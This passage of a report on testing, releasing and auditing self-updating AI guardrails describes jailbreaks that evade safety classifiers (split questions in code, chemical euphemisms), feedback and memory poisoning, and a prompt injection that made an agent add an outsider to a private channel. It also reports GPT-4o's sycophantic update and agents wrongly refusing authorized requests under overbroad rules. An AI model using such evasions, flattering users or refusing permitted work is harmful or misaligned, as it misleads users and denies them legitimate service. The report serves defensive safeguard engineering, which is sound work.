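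If nobody reviews the new version, the blue team approves a definition of harmful gambling requests and at least 30 examples, and in effect agrees in advance to release any model that passes the test. It does not approve the 4,000 generated examples or the new guardrail's verdicts on other subjects.

Those verdicts can change. During the gambling round, the guardrail's F1 score on a public moderation test set from OpenAI fell from 77.75 to 73.76, while its scores on two other public sets rose by two to three points. The blue team couldn't have foreseen the drop from the evidence package, and SESG's release test couldn't have stopped it, because the test covers only the new threat and earlier ones. The safety of agreeing to a release in advance therefore depends on how much the test covers.

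*Rapid Poison* (2026) shows that attackers can poison automated rapid-response pipelines, so the generated examples need careful checking as well as the original evidence.

Other systems require human review later in the process. At Uber, a program can suggest changes to a draft policy, but Pal and colleagues did not let it alter labels, approve its own draft or change the live policy. A human reviewer decides on the finished draft. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026) describes a document-sorting system that can start retraining automatically but holds the result in a "pending-review" queue. The new version must also score at least as well as the current one on every category the operator has marked as critical. SESG, by contrast, allows a loss of up to 5 points on each earlier threat.

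A reviewer at Sangfor could compare how the old and new versions behave, since the new weights can't be read the way Uber's reviewer reads a policy. If both versions judged the same 10,000 recent conversations and disagreed on 1% of them, reading those 100 conversations at three minutes each would take five hours. Staff time would rise from two hours to seven, and a round would take 21 to 29 hours, still well below the 40 to 90 hours of the manual process. The reviewer would know which users the update affects before it reaches them.

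## Testing a safeguard each time it changes

Reading the conversations where two versions disagree does not show how often the new version will be wrong in use, or whether a later update will undo the improvement. Both questions require measurement, and each measurement applies to only one version of the safeguard.

### Two kinds of predictability

People who call a safeguard predictable may mean that they know what it will do with a given input. If a bank's guardrail allows the question "Can I use my card at a casino?" on Monday, the bank expects it to allow the same question on Friday. People may instead mean that they know the safeguard's error rate in use, for example that it misses about 2 in every 1,000 attacks.

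A frozen safeguard offers the first kind, as long as it gives the same answer each time it reads the same text, but it can lose the second kind without any visible sign. Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and then left it unchanged. Over nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because the attacks changed, even though its verdict on any particular jailbreak stayed the same. The decline could be faster in a real product, because the experiment assumed that attackers did not know about the detector and did not try to evade it.

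Weekly retraining kept the miss rate low but gave up the first kind of predictability, since the detector could block a request that it had allowed a week earlier. The trade is also less favourable than it looks, because an operator may not know the detector's error rate. Piet and colleagues could measure the misses because they had reliable labels for the whole period, but an operator who retrains a detector on the detector's own labels needs a fresh, independently labelled sample to find out how often it is wrong.

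How stable a safeguard's verdicts should be depends on who relies on it. Companies that build products on a safeguard need stable verdicts, since a new refusal can break a working feature. For a team fighting scammers, stable verdicts are partly a weakness, because a message that gets through once will get through again.

### Why test results expire

A test result describes the version tested and the inputs used in the test. It can go out of date if either one changes.

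Anthropic's first classifiers trained on a written constitution, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked requests and answers separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past them. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and ask the model to assemble and answer it. An attacker could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the classifier checking the answer did not flag it. The classifiers' earlier results did not cover these attacks, though the classifiers themselves had not become worse. The attacks also made the model less capable. In a test of two of them, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other.

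The safeguard itself can also change after the test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Security researchers ask it legitimate questions, and it learns more about breaking into computers. Six months later, the original test results no longer reflect its hacking ability, even though nobody attacked it.

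Training a neural network on new examples can also overwrite what it learned from old ones, because everything it learns is stored in one shared set of weights. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The Oxford post warns that a general-purpose model could lose its safety training this way, because that training isn't stored in separate weights. All of a guardrail's training concerns safety. A guardrail that learns about gambling might become worse at recognizing attacks in classical Chinese, or start blocking harmless requests it had learned to allow.

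The post treats stored memory as a milder problem, since people can delete a bad entry. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues count memory as a form of learning in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. Their definition is more useful for testing, because a new memory entry can change a verdict just as new weights can.

### Proposals for systems that keep learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a system may drift from the version that evaluators tested, logs of what it learned, and a separation between stable parts and parts that learn. It concedes that "None of these are fully developed". That is fair for general-purpose models, but some guardrails already use simple forms of all three:

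| Proposal | Existing example | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Drift limit | SESG allows a loss of up to 5 points on each earlier threat | It limits each update, not the total loss |
| Update log | Uber records the policy version behind each decision | For a retrained classifier, a version number would not show what it had learned |
| Stable and changing parts | SISF's learned rules work alongside a separate GPT-4o check | The rules can still block harmless requests |

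Keeping the part of a safeguard that changes separate from the rest works best when that part can only add protection. SISF's rules cannot make GPT-4o miss an attack, so bad rules can only cause wrongful refusals. AdaptiveGuard also leaves its original weights unchanged, but its developers still have to retest everything because the small set of weights it adds affects every verdict, including those on familiar inputs.

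The Oxford post also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms that produce refusals survive each update. Such checks might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but researchers do not yet have mature tools for tracking these mechanisms as a model learns.

Pacchiardi and colleagues want evaluators to study how a system's behaviour changes as it learns. In a "sandbox", the system would go through long series of simulated interactions, some ordinary and some hostile. At intervals, the evaluators would switch off its learning and test it. Otherwise, a self-updating safeguard could learn from the test. The results would then be used to train a monitor to forecast how the system's behaviour will change, so that the system's operator could step in early.

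Such forecasts may fail for two reasons. Small differences in what a system experiences may grow into large differences in behaviour, as they do in weather. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and tests that begin near one may never reveal the others. Testing can prove that a problem exists but cannot rule one out, however many tests the system passes. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit how much a system learns before someone checks it, and "circuit-breakers" that pause or reverse learning when the system's behaviour becomes hard to predict.

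This is a research proposal, and the existing work it cites covers only narrow cases. Piet and colleagues came close to a sandbox for guardrails by feeding ten months of dated prompts to a detector that kept learning. But the attacks came from a fixed record, so they could not change in response to the detector as real attacks would.

Pacchiardi and colleagues turn to forecasting because nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every step if it learns separately for each user. Sangfor can test each version of its guardrail before release because the guardrail does one job and changes only a few times a month. A guardrail that kept a separate, constantly changing memory for every customer would have the same testing problem as the general-purpose system.

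### The release procedure

A careful release begins with tests that cannot affect users and exposes more people to the new version only as the evidence improves.

The developers first run the new version on fixed test sets, labelled cases they keep out of training and reuse for every version so that they can compare scores. These sets should cover each threat the safeguard has learned, harmless requests that resemble those threats, and a broad sample of ordinary traffic.

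Testers then check the safeguard against the new threat. They use labelled examples to see whether it recognizes attacks already collected, and red-teaming to see whether attackers can find others. Cunningham and colleagues offered rewards for jailbreaks that worked on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

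Participants found 13 such jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. The rate fell by about half, but this comparison alone is weak evidence. At the old rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four jailbreaks on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. A version of the new design that uses less compute had 5 in 569,000 attempts, which makes the improvement more believable.

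Red-team results also depend on who attacks. No participant in the reward programme found a jailbreak that made the cheaper version answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The third step is a trial run on live traffic in shadow mode. In such a trial, Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's traffic. On the service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, that would be 500 flags, which reviewers could read in 25 hours. A low flag rate is useful only if the safeguard still catches attacks, so reviewers should label a sample of the flags and of the cases where the new and old versions disagree.

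After the trial, the new version takes over part of the traffic. This partial release reveals excessive blocking quickly but missed harm slowly. On the same service, 1% of traffic is 10,000 conversations a day, about 10 of them harmful. If the update raises the false positive rate from 1% to 1.5%, wrongful blocks rise from about 100 to 150 a day, a clear difference within a day. If recall falls from 95% to 85%, misses rise from one every two days to three every two days. Noticing that would take about a week even if reviewers found every miss, so developers need to measure recall in the earlier steps. They should also assign versions by account, because if the software chose one at random for each conversation, attackers could resend a request until it reached the weaker version.

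The last step is to prepare for rollback. The team should decide before the release which results will trigger it, because bad figures are easy to explain away once a product is live. The team also needs to save the old thresholds, rules and memory along with the old weights, because combining old weights with new memory creates a third version that nobody has tested.

Even a company that trains each version from the original base model, as Sangfor does, must keep the bad version's labels out of later training data. Rolling back also reopens the gap that the update closed, so the company may need a narrow temporary rule against the new threat.

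### Losses that add up

SESG's release rule covers the first two steps. It requires an F1 score of at least 95 on the new threat and allows a loss of no more than 5 points elsewhere. SESG measures each loss from the previous version, so losses can add up over several releases without breaking the limit.

The guardrail learned to recognize attacks in classical Chinese in the first round, scoring 96.65. The table shows how far that score could have fallen while every release still passed, alongside the actual scores reported in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*.

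| Version | Lowest score that SESG's rule could allow | Actual score | Lowest score with a fixed baseline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | – | 96.65 | – |
| 2 | 91.65 | 96.11 | 91.65 |
| 3 | 86.65 | 95.56 | 91.65 |
| 4 | 81.65 | 95.23 | 91.65 |
| 5 | 76.65 | 96.41 | 91.65 |
| 6 | 71.65 | 96.24 | 91.65 |

Over five releases, the rule would allow a loss of 25 points. The guardrail could have fallen to 71.65, below the 72.68 it scored before it was trained on classical Chinese. It actually lost only 0.41 points, probably because SESG retrains on the data from every earlier round.

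The fifth round came closer to a gradual decline than the final scores show. After the first stage of training, the scores on all four earlier threats had fallen by 1.5 to 2 points. SESG's extra training stage then recovered most or all of each loss, but it ran only because the score on the new threat, harmful requests framed as role-play, was 93.46. If that score had reached 95, SESG would have followed its rule and released the version with all four losses.

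The simplest remedy for gradual decline is to compare each version with a fixed baseline, such as the score on the day the guardrail first learned the threat. A 5-point limit then means 5 points in total. Drug researchers call this decline "bio-creep", because each drug in a series can pass a comparison with the previous one while the drugs become steadily worse. But Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) showed with simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that a fixed baseline has its own weakness. They studied medical software, for which US regulators can authorise some later changes in advance.

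In one simulation, a developer repeatedly proposed versions that lost 2.5 points on one of two measures and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. In a second, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Every policy allowed a loss of up to 5 points. The table gives the final sensitivity, the medical term for recall.

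| A new version must match | Gradually worse proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---:|---:|
| The last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every approved version so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing a proposal with only the last version failed when the proposals got gradually worse. Comparing it with only the original failed when the software had improved, because a new version could lose most of the improvement and still match the original. Comparing it with every approved version did well in both cases, but approved good updates more slowly. In a simulation where each proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3%, compared with 77.1% when a proposal had to match only the last version.

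An equivalent rule for SESG would let a new version score, on each threat, up to 5 points below the best score of any released version. All six versions would have passed, so Sangfor could have adopted this rule without delaying a release.

### How much a small test set can show

SESG's rule treats each score as exact, but a score depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test set. For a false positive rate *p* measured on *n* harmless cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

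1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

With 500 cases and a rate of 1.5%, the margin is about 1.1 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.6%. On the service with 999,000 harmless conversations a day, that would mean between about 4,000 and 26,000 wrongful blocks a day. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes about 57,000.

Real test sets are often this small or smaller. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers caused all of them, the margin of error is about 0.17 points. Sangfor's test set for dangerous safety advice has 128 harmful cases and 56 harmless ones. A guardrail could allow all 56 harmless cases and still block about 5% of such requests in use.

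Developers can learn more from the same test cases by comparing the two versions' verdicts on each one. Suppose the old version wrongly blocks 8 of 500 harmless requests and the new one wrongly blocks 12. If the 12 include the original 8, the new version has made four new mistakes and corrected none. By chance alone, all four disagreements would go against the new version about 6% of the time. If the versions share only two mistakes, the new one has corrected six and made ten others, and a split at least that unfavourable would occur by chance about 23% of the time. The first result is therefore stronger evidence of a decline, even though the totals are the same.

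The burden of proof also matters when the test set is small. A company can release an update unless the test finds damage, or only if the test shows that any damage is below a set limit. With few cases, the first policy approves almost every update, and a company could make approval easier by testing less. The stricter policies that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied put the burden of proof on the developer, so too little data delays the update.

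### Testing many changes

A safeguard that changes often will fail some tests by chance. SISF generated an average of 240 rules in each trial. If an operator tested 240 harmless changes with a 5% false-alarm rate, about 12 would fail. The operator could retest those 12 on fresh cases, and on average fewer than one would fail again. Requiring stronger evidence before failing each change would also reduce false alarms, but it would make real damage easier to miss.

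The operator also has to test the complete set of rules, because testing them one at a time can miss damage that appears only when they work together. SISF's rules together blocked 4.38% of harmless requests, an average of less than 0.02% per rule. If each rule had blocked an equal share with no overlap, a test of one rule on 500 harmless requests would have had a more than 90% chance of showing no blocked requests.

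Reusing the same test cases can also make a safeguard look better than it is. Suppose a developer builds ten versions that all have a true false positive rate of 1.5%, tests them on the same 500 harmless requests, and releases the one with the best score. If their mistakes are independent, the best score will be about 0.7% on average. The rate would appear to have halved, although nothing had improved. Real versions tend to share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller.

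Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, propose telling the developer only whether each version passed. The developer can still use that result to choose the next version. The second version may depend on whether the first passed, and the third on both earlier results, so five rounds involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible tests. To keep the chance of approving any bad version below 5%, the simplest correction divides the 5% equally among all 31 tests, but the resulting limit of about 0.16% each is so strict that many good updates would fail.

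Feng and colleagues therefore let an approved version's share of the 5% carry over to later tests. A developer who expects every update to succeed could give the first test the full 5%, which would carry over to the next test after each approval. But after one failure, nothing would be left for further tests on that data. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, such methods approved substantially more good updates than the simple correction while controlling the risk of approving bad ones.

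These guarantees depend on the test cases continuing to represent current use. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) warns that the usual methods for controlling errors over a series of tests fail when the data change over time. In one of the 2019 simulations, the proposed versions were worse on average but looked better at certain moments. A policy that compared them with every approved version had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, versus 71.2% for software that never changed.

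A guardrail has this problem whenever attackers change their methods. Its operator needs a newly labelled sample of current traffic for each release, as well as the fixed test sets. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts review medical software thoroughly every couple of years and let an automatic procedure approve changes in between. Two years would be far too long for a guardrail, since the frozen jailbreak detector's miss rate rose more than 25-fold in nine months.

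## Handling feedback that is noisy, one-sided or hostile

Labelling fresh samples is expensive, so companies also rely on feedback from users, who click "report spam", complain about a refusal or give an answer a thumbs-down. Some of this feedback is mistaken, some errors go unreported, and some reports come from attackers. All three problems affect both safeguards that wait for human review and those that update themselves.

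### Reports that conflict

Users make mistakes, but they also disagree. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explains that Gmail defined spam as anything the user did not want. By that definition, the same newsletter can be spam to one subscriber and welcome to another.

LiSA, which researchers at Google and Seoul National University published in May 2026, uses an evidence threshold for broad policies to guard against mistaken reports, and local rules to deal with disagreements. In one test, LiSA wrote a broad policy that people in confidential jobs may share public information, such as event schedules.

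To decide whether to use a broad policy, LiSA estimates the policy's reliability, which is the probability that it gives the right answer on a new case. At first, LiSA treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *s* reports that support the policy and *c* that contradict it, LiSA's confidence is:

confidence = 5% quantile of Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

Beta is a probability distribution over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as reports accumulate. By this estimate, the true reliability has a 95% chance of being above the 5% quantile. Without contradictions, the formula simplifies to 0.05^(1 ÷ (*s* + 1)). By default, LiSA uses a policy once its confidence reaches 0.55.

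| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Share in support | Confidence | In use? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.61 | Yes |
| 7 | 1 | 88% | 0.57 | Yes |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 100% | 0.87 | Yes |

LiSA considers the number of reports supporting a policy as well as their share. The share alone would be the same for a policy with one supporting report and a policy with twenty, if no reports contradicted either. LiSA also requires more support when reports conflict, so a policy with five contradicting reports needs about 15 supporting ones.

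Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three benchmarks, two about privacy and one about harmful tasks for AI agents. On each simulated day, the guardrail classified 50 or 60 cases and then received labels for the ones it got wrong. In some runs, they flipped 10% or 20% of these labels at random. The table gives the average F1 scores after the last day. "Stored cases" is a method that looks up similar past errors, and "broad policies only" has neither local rules nor a confidence threshold.

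| Method | Correct labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fixed guardrail | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Stored cases | 89.1 | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Broad policies only | 93.6 | 88.2 | 85.7 |
| LiSA | 96.2 | 93.3 | 91.7 |

Broad policies outperform stored cases when the labels are correct, but they also apply a wrong label to many later decisions. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA kept about two thirds of its improvement over the fixed guardrail, while the method with only broad policies kept one third. Much of the difference comes from the confidence formula. Without it, LiSA scored 85.4 at the same noise level, and with a threshold based on the share of supporting reports it scored 88.3.

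When the labels were correct, removing the local rules lowered LiSA's score from 96.2 to 93.1, while removing the confidence threshold lowered it only to 95.9. The model that writes the policies also makes a large difference. With correct labels and the weakest of three policy-writing models, LiSA scored 91.5, about the same as it did with the best model when a fifth of the labels were wrong.

Real feedback could do more damage than this simulation suggests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real reports may be delayed, related to each other or systematically wrong. LiSA's formula treats each report as independent evidence. If 20% of reports are wrong at random, the chance that five are all wrong is about 0.03%. But five colleagues who misunderstand the same company rule could easily all send wrong reports, which would be enough to put a bad policy into use.

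The simulated mistakes also differ from real ones. The guardrail received labels only for decisions it had got wrong, and there are only two labels, so a flipped label always agrees with the guardrail's original decision. A real user who complains by mistake objects to a correct decision. The test includes no such complaints, even though a good guardrail makes far more correct decisions than wrong ones.

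Random mistakes can also make a settled question look disputed. If ten similar cases should all have the same label and 20% of labels are flipped, there is an 89% chance that at least one label differs from the rest. LiSA would then write local rules for both labels, and the confidence threshold does not apply to local rules.

Human review removes some of this noise. If three reviewers each mislabel 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But a majority vote can't settle whether a newsletter is spam if its readers want different things. *Improving Spam Filtering by Detecting Gray Mail* (2007) calls such messages "gray mail". The most reliable sign was that people had labelled copies of the same mass mailing differently. LiSA uses a similar sign to decide when to write local rules. When reviewers see this pattern, they should consider letting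 each customer choose, since any single label will be wrong for some of them.

### Errors that nobody reports

People can report only the errors they notice. An email user sees the spam that reaches the inbox but may never find the job offer in the spam folder, so user reports tend to make an email filter stricter. Reports tend to make a chat guardrail more permissive, because users know when it refuses a request, but someone who gets a fraud script past it has no reason to report the error.

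Suppose a chat guardrail wrongly blocks 200 harmless requests a week and misses 200 harmful ones. Users report 10% of the wrongful blocks, and outsiders report 1% of the misses. Each week, a program adjusts the threshold to reduce whichever error gets more reports. Each step towards blocking less cuts wrongful blocks by 20% and increases misses by 25%.

| Steps taken | Wrongful blocks | Misses | Reports of wrongful blocks | Reports of misses |
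|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 200 | 200 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 160 | 250 | 16 | 3 |
| 2 | 128 | 313 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 102 | 391 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 82 | 488 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 | 66 | 610 | 7 | 6 |

After five steps, the two kinds of report are nearly balanced and the threshold stays close to its new level. Misses have tripled, and total errors have risen from 400 to 676. But reports have fallen from 22 to 13, so a manager who watched only the reports would think the guardrail had improved.

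Checking the reports would not prevent this. Even if reviewers confirmed that all 22 of the original reports were correct, the program would still loosen the threshold, because the reports are not a representative sample of the errors.

LiSA's confidence formula can't correct for missing reports either. Kim and colleagues' simulation reported every mistake to the guardrail, whether it had blocked too much or too little. In a real chat product, 20 complaints about refusals could give a permissive policy a confidence of 0.87, and people who then misused the policy would not send the contradicting reports that should lower that confidence.

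*Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that missing labels of this kind can severely impair simple methods that learn from their mistakes. Researchers call the problem "apple tasting" because the only way to tell whether an apple is good is to taste it.

Treating unreported messages as correctly classified can also produce wrong labels. Gmail's users marked only the filter's errors, so Google had to choose other messages as examples of correct decisions. Taylor and colleagues warn that if fewer than half of the recipients reported a new kind of spam, most copies of it could enter the training data as good mail. They also write that users' rare visits to the spam folder demonstrate the filter's precision, but this is weak evidence because they name those rare visits as a reason wrongly blocked mail goes unreported.

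A company can correct the imbalance if it knows what share of each type of error people report. In the example, 20 reports at a 10% reporting rate and 2 reports at a 1% rate both imply 200 errors, so the threshold should stay where it is. To estimate the reporting rates, the company has to label a random sample of decisions itself and compare the errors it finds with the reports it received.

Auditing blocked requests usually takes much less work than auditing allowed ones. On the earlier service with 1,000,000 conversations a day, most flags were false alarms, so even a small sample of flagged conversations would reveal the problem. Random checks of allowed conversations, however, found only one miss about every 20 days. An email provider can therefore check for its unreported errors with little work, while a chat company needs targeted searches and outside leads as well as random samples.

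Even a careful audit may not settle whether a block was right. A reviewer who reads a request for dating profiles may not know whether the sender runs a real agency. For low-risk content such as newsletters, the company could let a small random share of blocked items through and see whether problems follow. This would not be reasonable for requests about nerve agents.

Appeals can supply the missing context, such as proof that the dating agency exists. But only people who know about a block and think it worth contesting will appeal, so appeals are better for finding wrongful blocks than for counting them. Making errors easier to find can also help attackers. Taylor and colleagues note that Google could have sorted the spam folder by score to help users find good mail, but spammers who test their own messages would also have learned from the order.

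### Feedback meant to mislead

A group of users can corrupt a learning system within hours. According to the BBC's *Tay* (2016), Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay for 18-to-24-year-olds on social media, and a coordinated group soon got it to post racist messages and deny the Holocaust. Microsoft switched it off within 24 hours. Because Tay was a chatbot rather than a safeguard, the case is weak evidence of how well an attack on a filter would work.

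Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter between late November 2017 and early 2018. Spammers marked huge amounts of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to accept it. Bursztein does not state how much damage these attempts did.

He recommends limiting how much training data any one user or small group can supply. This works only if fake accounts are expensive to create. He also recommends two of the release checks described earlier: comparing the new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, and running it on a fixed test set. These checks can catch a bad update even when the false reports look genuine.

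An attack can work even when every label is correct. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) made SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, practically useless by controlling 1% of its training messages. They designed the messages so that the filter would treat ordinary mail as spam. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the messages were unusually long. When they made up 2% of the training messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training data.

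A human reviewer would have correctly labelled every one of these messages as spam. Nelson and colleagues had more success with a defence that measured how training on each message affected the filter and excluded those that seriously harmed it.

Recent tests of learning guardrails suggest that deliberately false feedback may cause more wrongful refusals than successful attacks. *Membrane* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a guardrail that stores each kind of attack in memory next to a similar but harmless request. The researchers added false feedback at a rate of 20%. When the feedback labelled harmless requests as harmful, wrongful refusals rose from 10.8% to 15.4%. When it labelled harmful requests as harmless, the attack success rate rose only from 2.1% to 2.5%, while wrongful refusals rose from 5.0% to 9.2%. The published rates are consistent with 240 harmful and 240 harmless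 test requests, in which case only one more attack succeeded.

In a harsher test, the attacker could write directly into the guardrail's memory. Wrongful refusals rose to 32.1%, but the attack success rate never exceeded 2.5%. Giving unvetted entries a tenth of the normal weight brought wrongful refusals back to 10.8%. At that weight, the false entries never reached the guardrail. Honest unvetted entries might not reach it either, so this protection could make the guardrail slower to learn.

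An attacker can also exploit a safeguard that correctly recognizes an attack. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) tested SED, a defence for AI agents that use tools such as workplace chat. An AI judge checks what the agent did, and if it finds harm, a model writes a rule that the agent must follow in later tasks.

In the test, hidden instructions in material that the agent read led it to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly labeled this harmful, but the new rule often discouraged adding people in general. The agent completed all 50 authorized requests to add or invite people without this attack, but only 18 after it, and 26 in a repeat of the experiment. SED still blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the original attack, and unrelated tasks went as well as before. Later harmless use weakened the effect, but the rule stayed in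 memory.

The result applies only to agents that follow the hidden instructions. Three newer models ignored them, so SED had no attack to learn from. Noor and Jiang tried five times to corrupt SED more directly, for example by planting false evidence for the judge, but failed each time. But SED can learn a bad rule without an attacker. The judge sometimes labelled legitimate actions, such as adding an internal colleague to a channel, as harmful, and SED could then write a rule against them. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happened.

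In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, humans confirm failures as part of the update process. Their confirmation would not have stopped this attack, because the threat was real, but a reviewer who read the new rule might have noticed that it was too broad.

Noor and Jiang automated this check. Before SED saved a rule, a program looked for missing limits, such as an exception for authorized users, and tested the rule on eight legitimate requests. It sent broad rules back for rewriting. The check raised the share of authorized requests the agent completed from 52% to 88%. Showing the rule-writing model a similar harmless case raised it to 82%. With another agent model, the harmless case worked better than the check, raising the share from 44% to 72%, while the check raised it to 60%.

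Some wrongful refusals continued even when the rule had the right exception, because the agent applied it too cautiously. A reviewer should therefore check the agent's behavior under the new rule as well as the rule's wording.

### A reviewed update that went wrong

Human reviewers can approve a harmful change when most of their evidence has the same flaw. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. People had reviewed and approved this model update much as they would a filter update.

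OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT‑4o made the model more sycophantic. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing rewards used in training. It also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

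Before the release, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it, so the testers' impressions were the only grounds for delaying the update. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

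The trial with users was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on some of the same evidence. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials. If people prefer flattering answers, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and their ratings in the trial will then make that model look better.

The same mistake is easy to make with a safeguard. In the earlier example, a program loosened the guardrail's threshold in response to user complaints. A company that then decided whether to release the update by counting complaints would approve the looser guardrail, even though it missed three times as many harmful requests.

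OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday 27 April, it had learned from internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong, though user feedback had also helped cause the problem. That night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who considers it risky to use thumbs-up data at all. OpenAI says the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both views are compatible with investigating answers that get a thumbs-down without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up.

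Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and to invite some users to try certain updates early. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update but might miss a different fault that users like. To catch that kind of fault, the company would have to take a tester's vague unease seriously and delay the release until it found the cause.

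## Assigning responsibility for a change

Accountability here means that someone can explain why a change happened and has to put right the harm it did. OpenAI could explain what went wrong with the sycophantic update because it knew what the update contained, which tests it had passed, what the expert testers thought of it, and when the rollout and the rollback began. A company without such facts about a change to a safeguard can't explain the change, though it can still apologize for it.

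### What a change record must contain

A change record describes a single update in enough detail for someone to take responsibility for it months later, while the five questions on control cover how a company's updates work in general.

Suppose that on 14 May the owner of a legitimate dating agency asks a chat service to write a welcome message for new members, and the fraud filter blocks the request. The table shows what the record might contain at two imaginary companies. The first reviews every change to its filter, and the second lets software add rules without approval.

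| Entry | Reviewed update | Automatic update |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Filter 31, which replaced filter 30 | Rule 412, added to filter 30 |
| Evidence | 40 requests from a scam network, labelled by two analysts | One request that an AI judge labelled harmful |
| Author | An analyst, who rewrote the filter's policy text | A rule-writing model, with its version and instructions |
| Approver | The policy manager, who saw the new text and the test results | Nobody for this rule; the head of safeguards authorized automatic rules on 3 March |
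| Tests | 6 of 500 harmless requests blocked; no dating businesses among the 500 | A check of the rule's format |
| Time in force | 12 May, 16:00, to 20 May, 11:00 | 12 May, 02:14, to 20 May, 11:00 |
| Rollback | An engineer restored filter 30 after an appeal | An operator switched off rule 412 after an appeal |

The evidence entry should include the cases themselves and the source of each label, because a summary such as "dating scams" doesn't show whether the labels were right. The approver entry should record what the approver saw, since someone who read only the policy text can't answer for test results. The rollback entry should record who noticed the problem and when, and whether staff removed the faulty labels from the data for later versions.

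The agency's owner can use the record only if the company can connect it to the refusal she received. The log therefore has to include the version of the filter that made each decision, as at Uber. If the safeguard also reads stored memory, as LiSA does, the log has to identify the state of that memory, including the report counts behind each policy.

### Tracing one wrongful block

At the first company, the owner appeals and an employee finds that filter 31 blocked her request. He runs the request several times on filters 30 and 31. Filter 30 allows it and filter 31 blocks it, so the update caused the refusal. If both had blocked it, he would have needed to check earlier versions.

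The company can then use the record to narrow down the mistake. The analysts labelled the 40 scam requests correctly, but the new policy text was too broad, and the test could not reveal this because it included no real dating businesses. The analyst is responsible for the text, whoever built the test set is responsible for the gap in it, and the manager is responsible for approving a filter against dating scams without asking how it treated dating agencies. The company can fix the test as well as the filter.

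At the second company, the change can be traced through the log to rule 412. The judge was right about the original request, but the rule-writing model produced a rule that covers every dating agency. No person chose this rule, but according to the record, the head of safeguards decided on 3 March to let a model's rules take effect after only a format check. He can explain why he required no test on harmless requests and why the rules had no expiry date.

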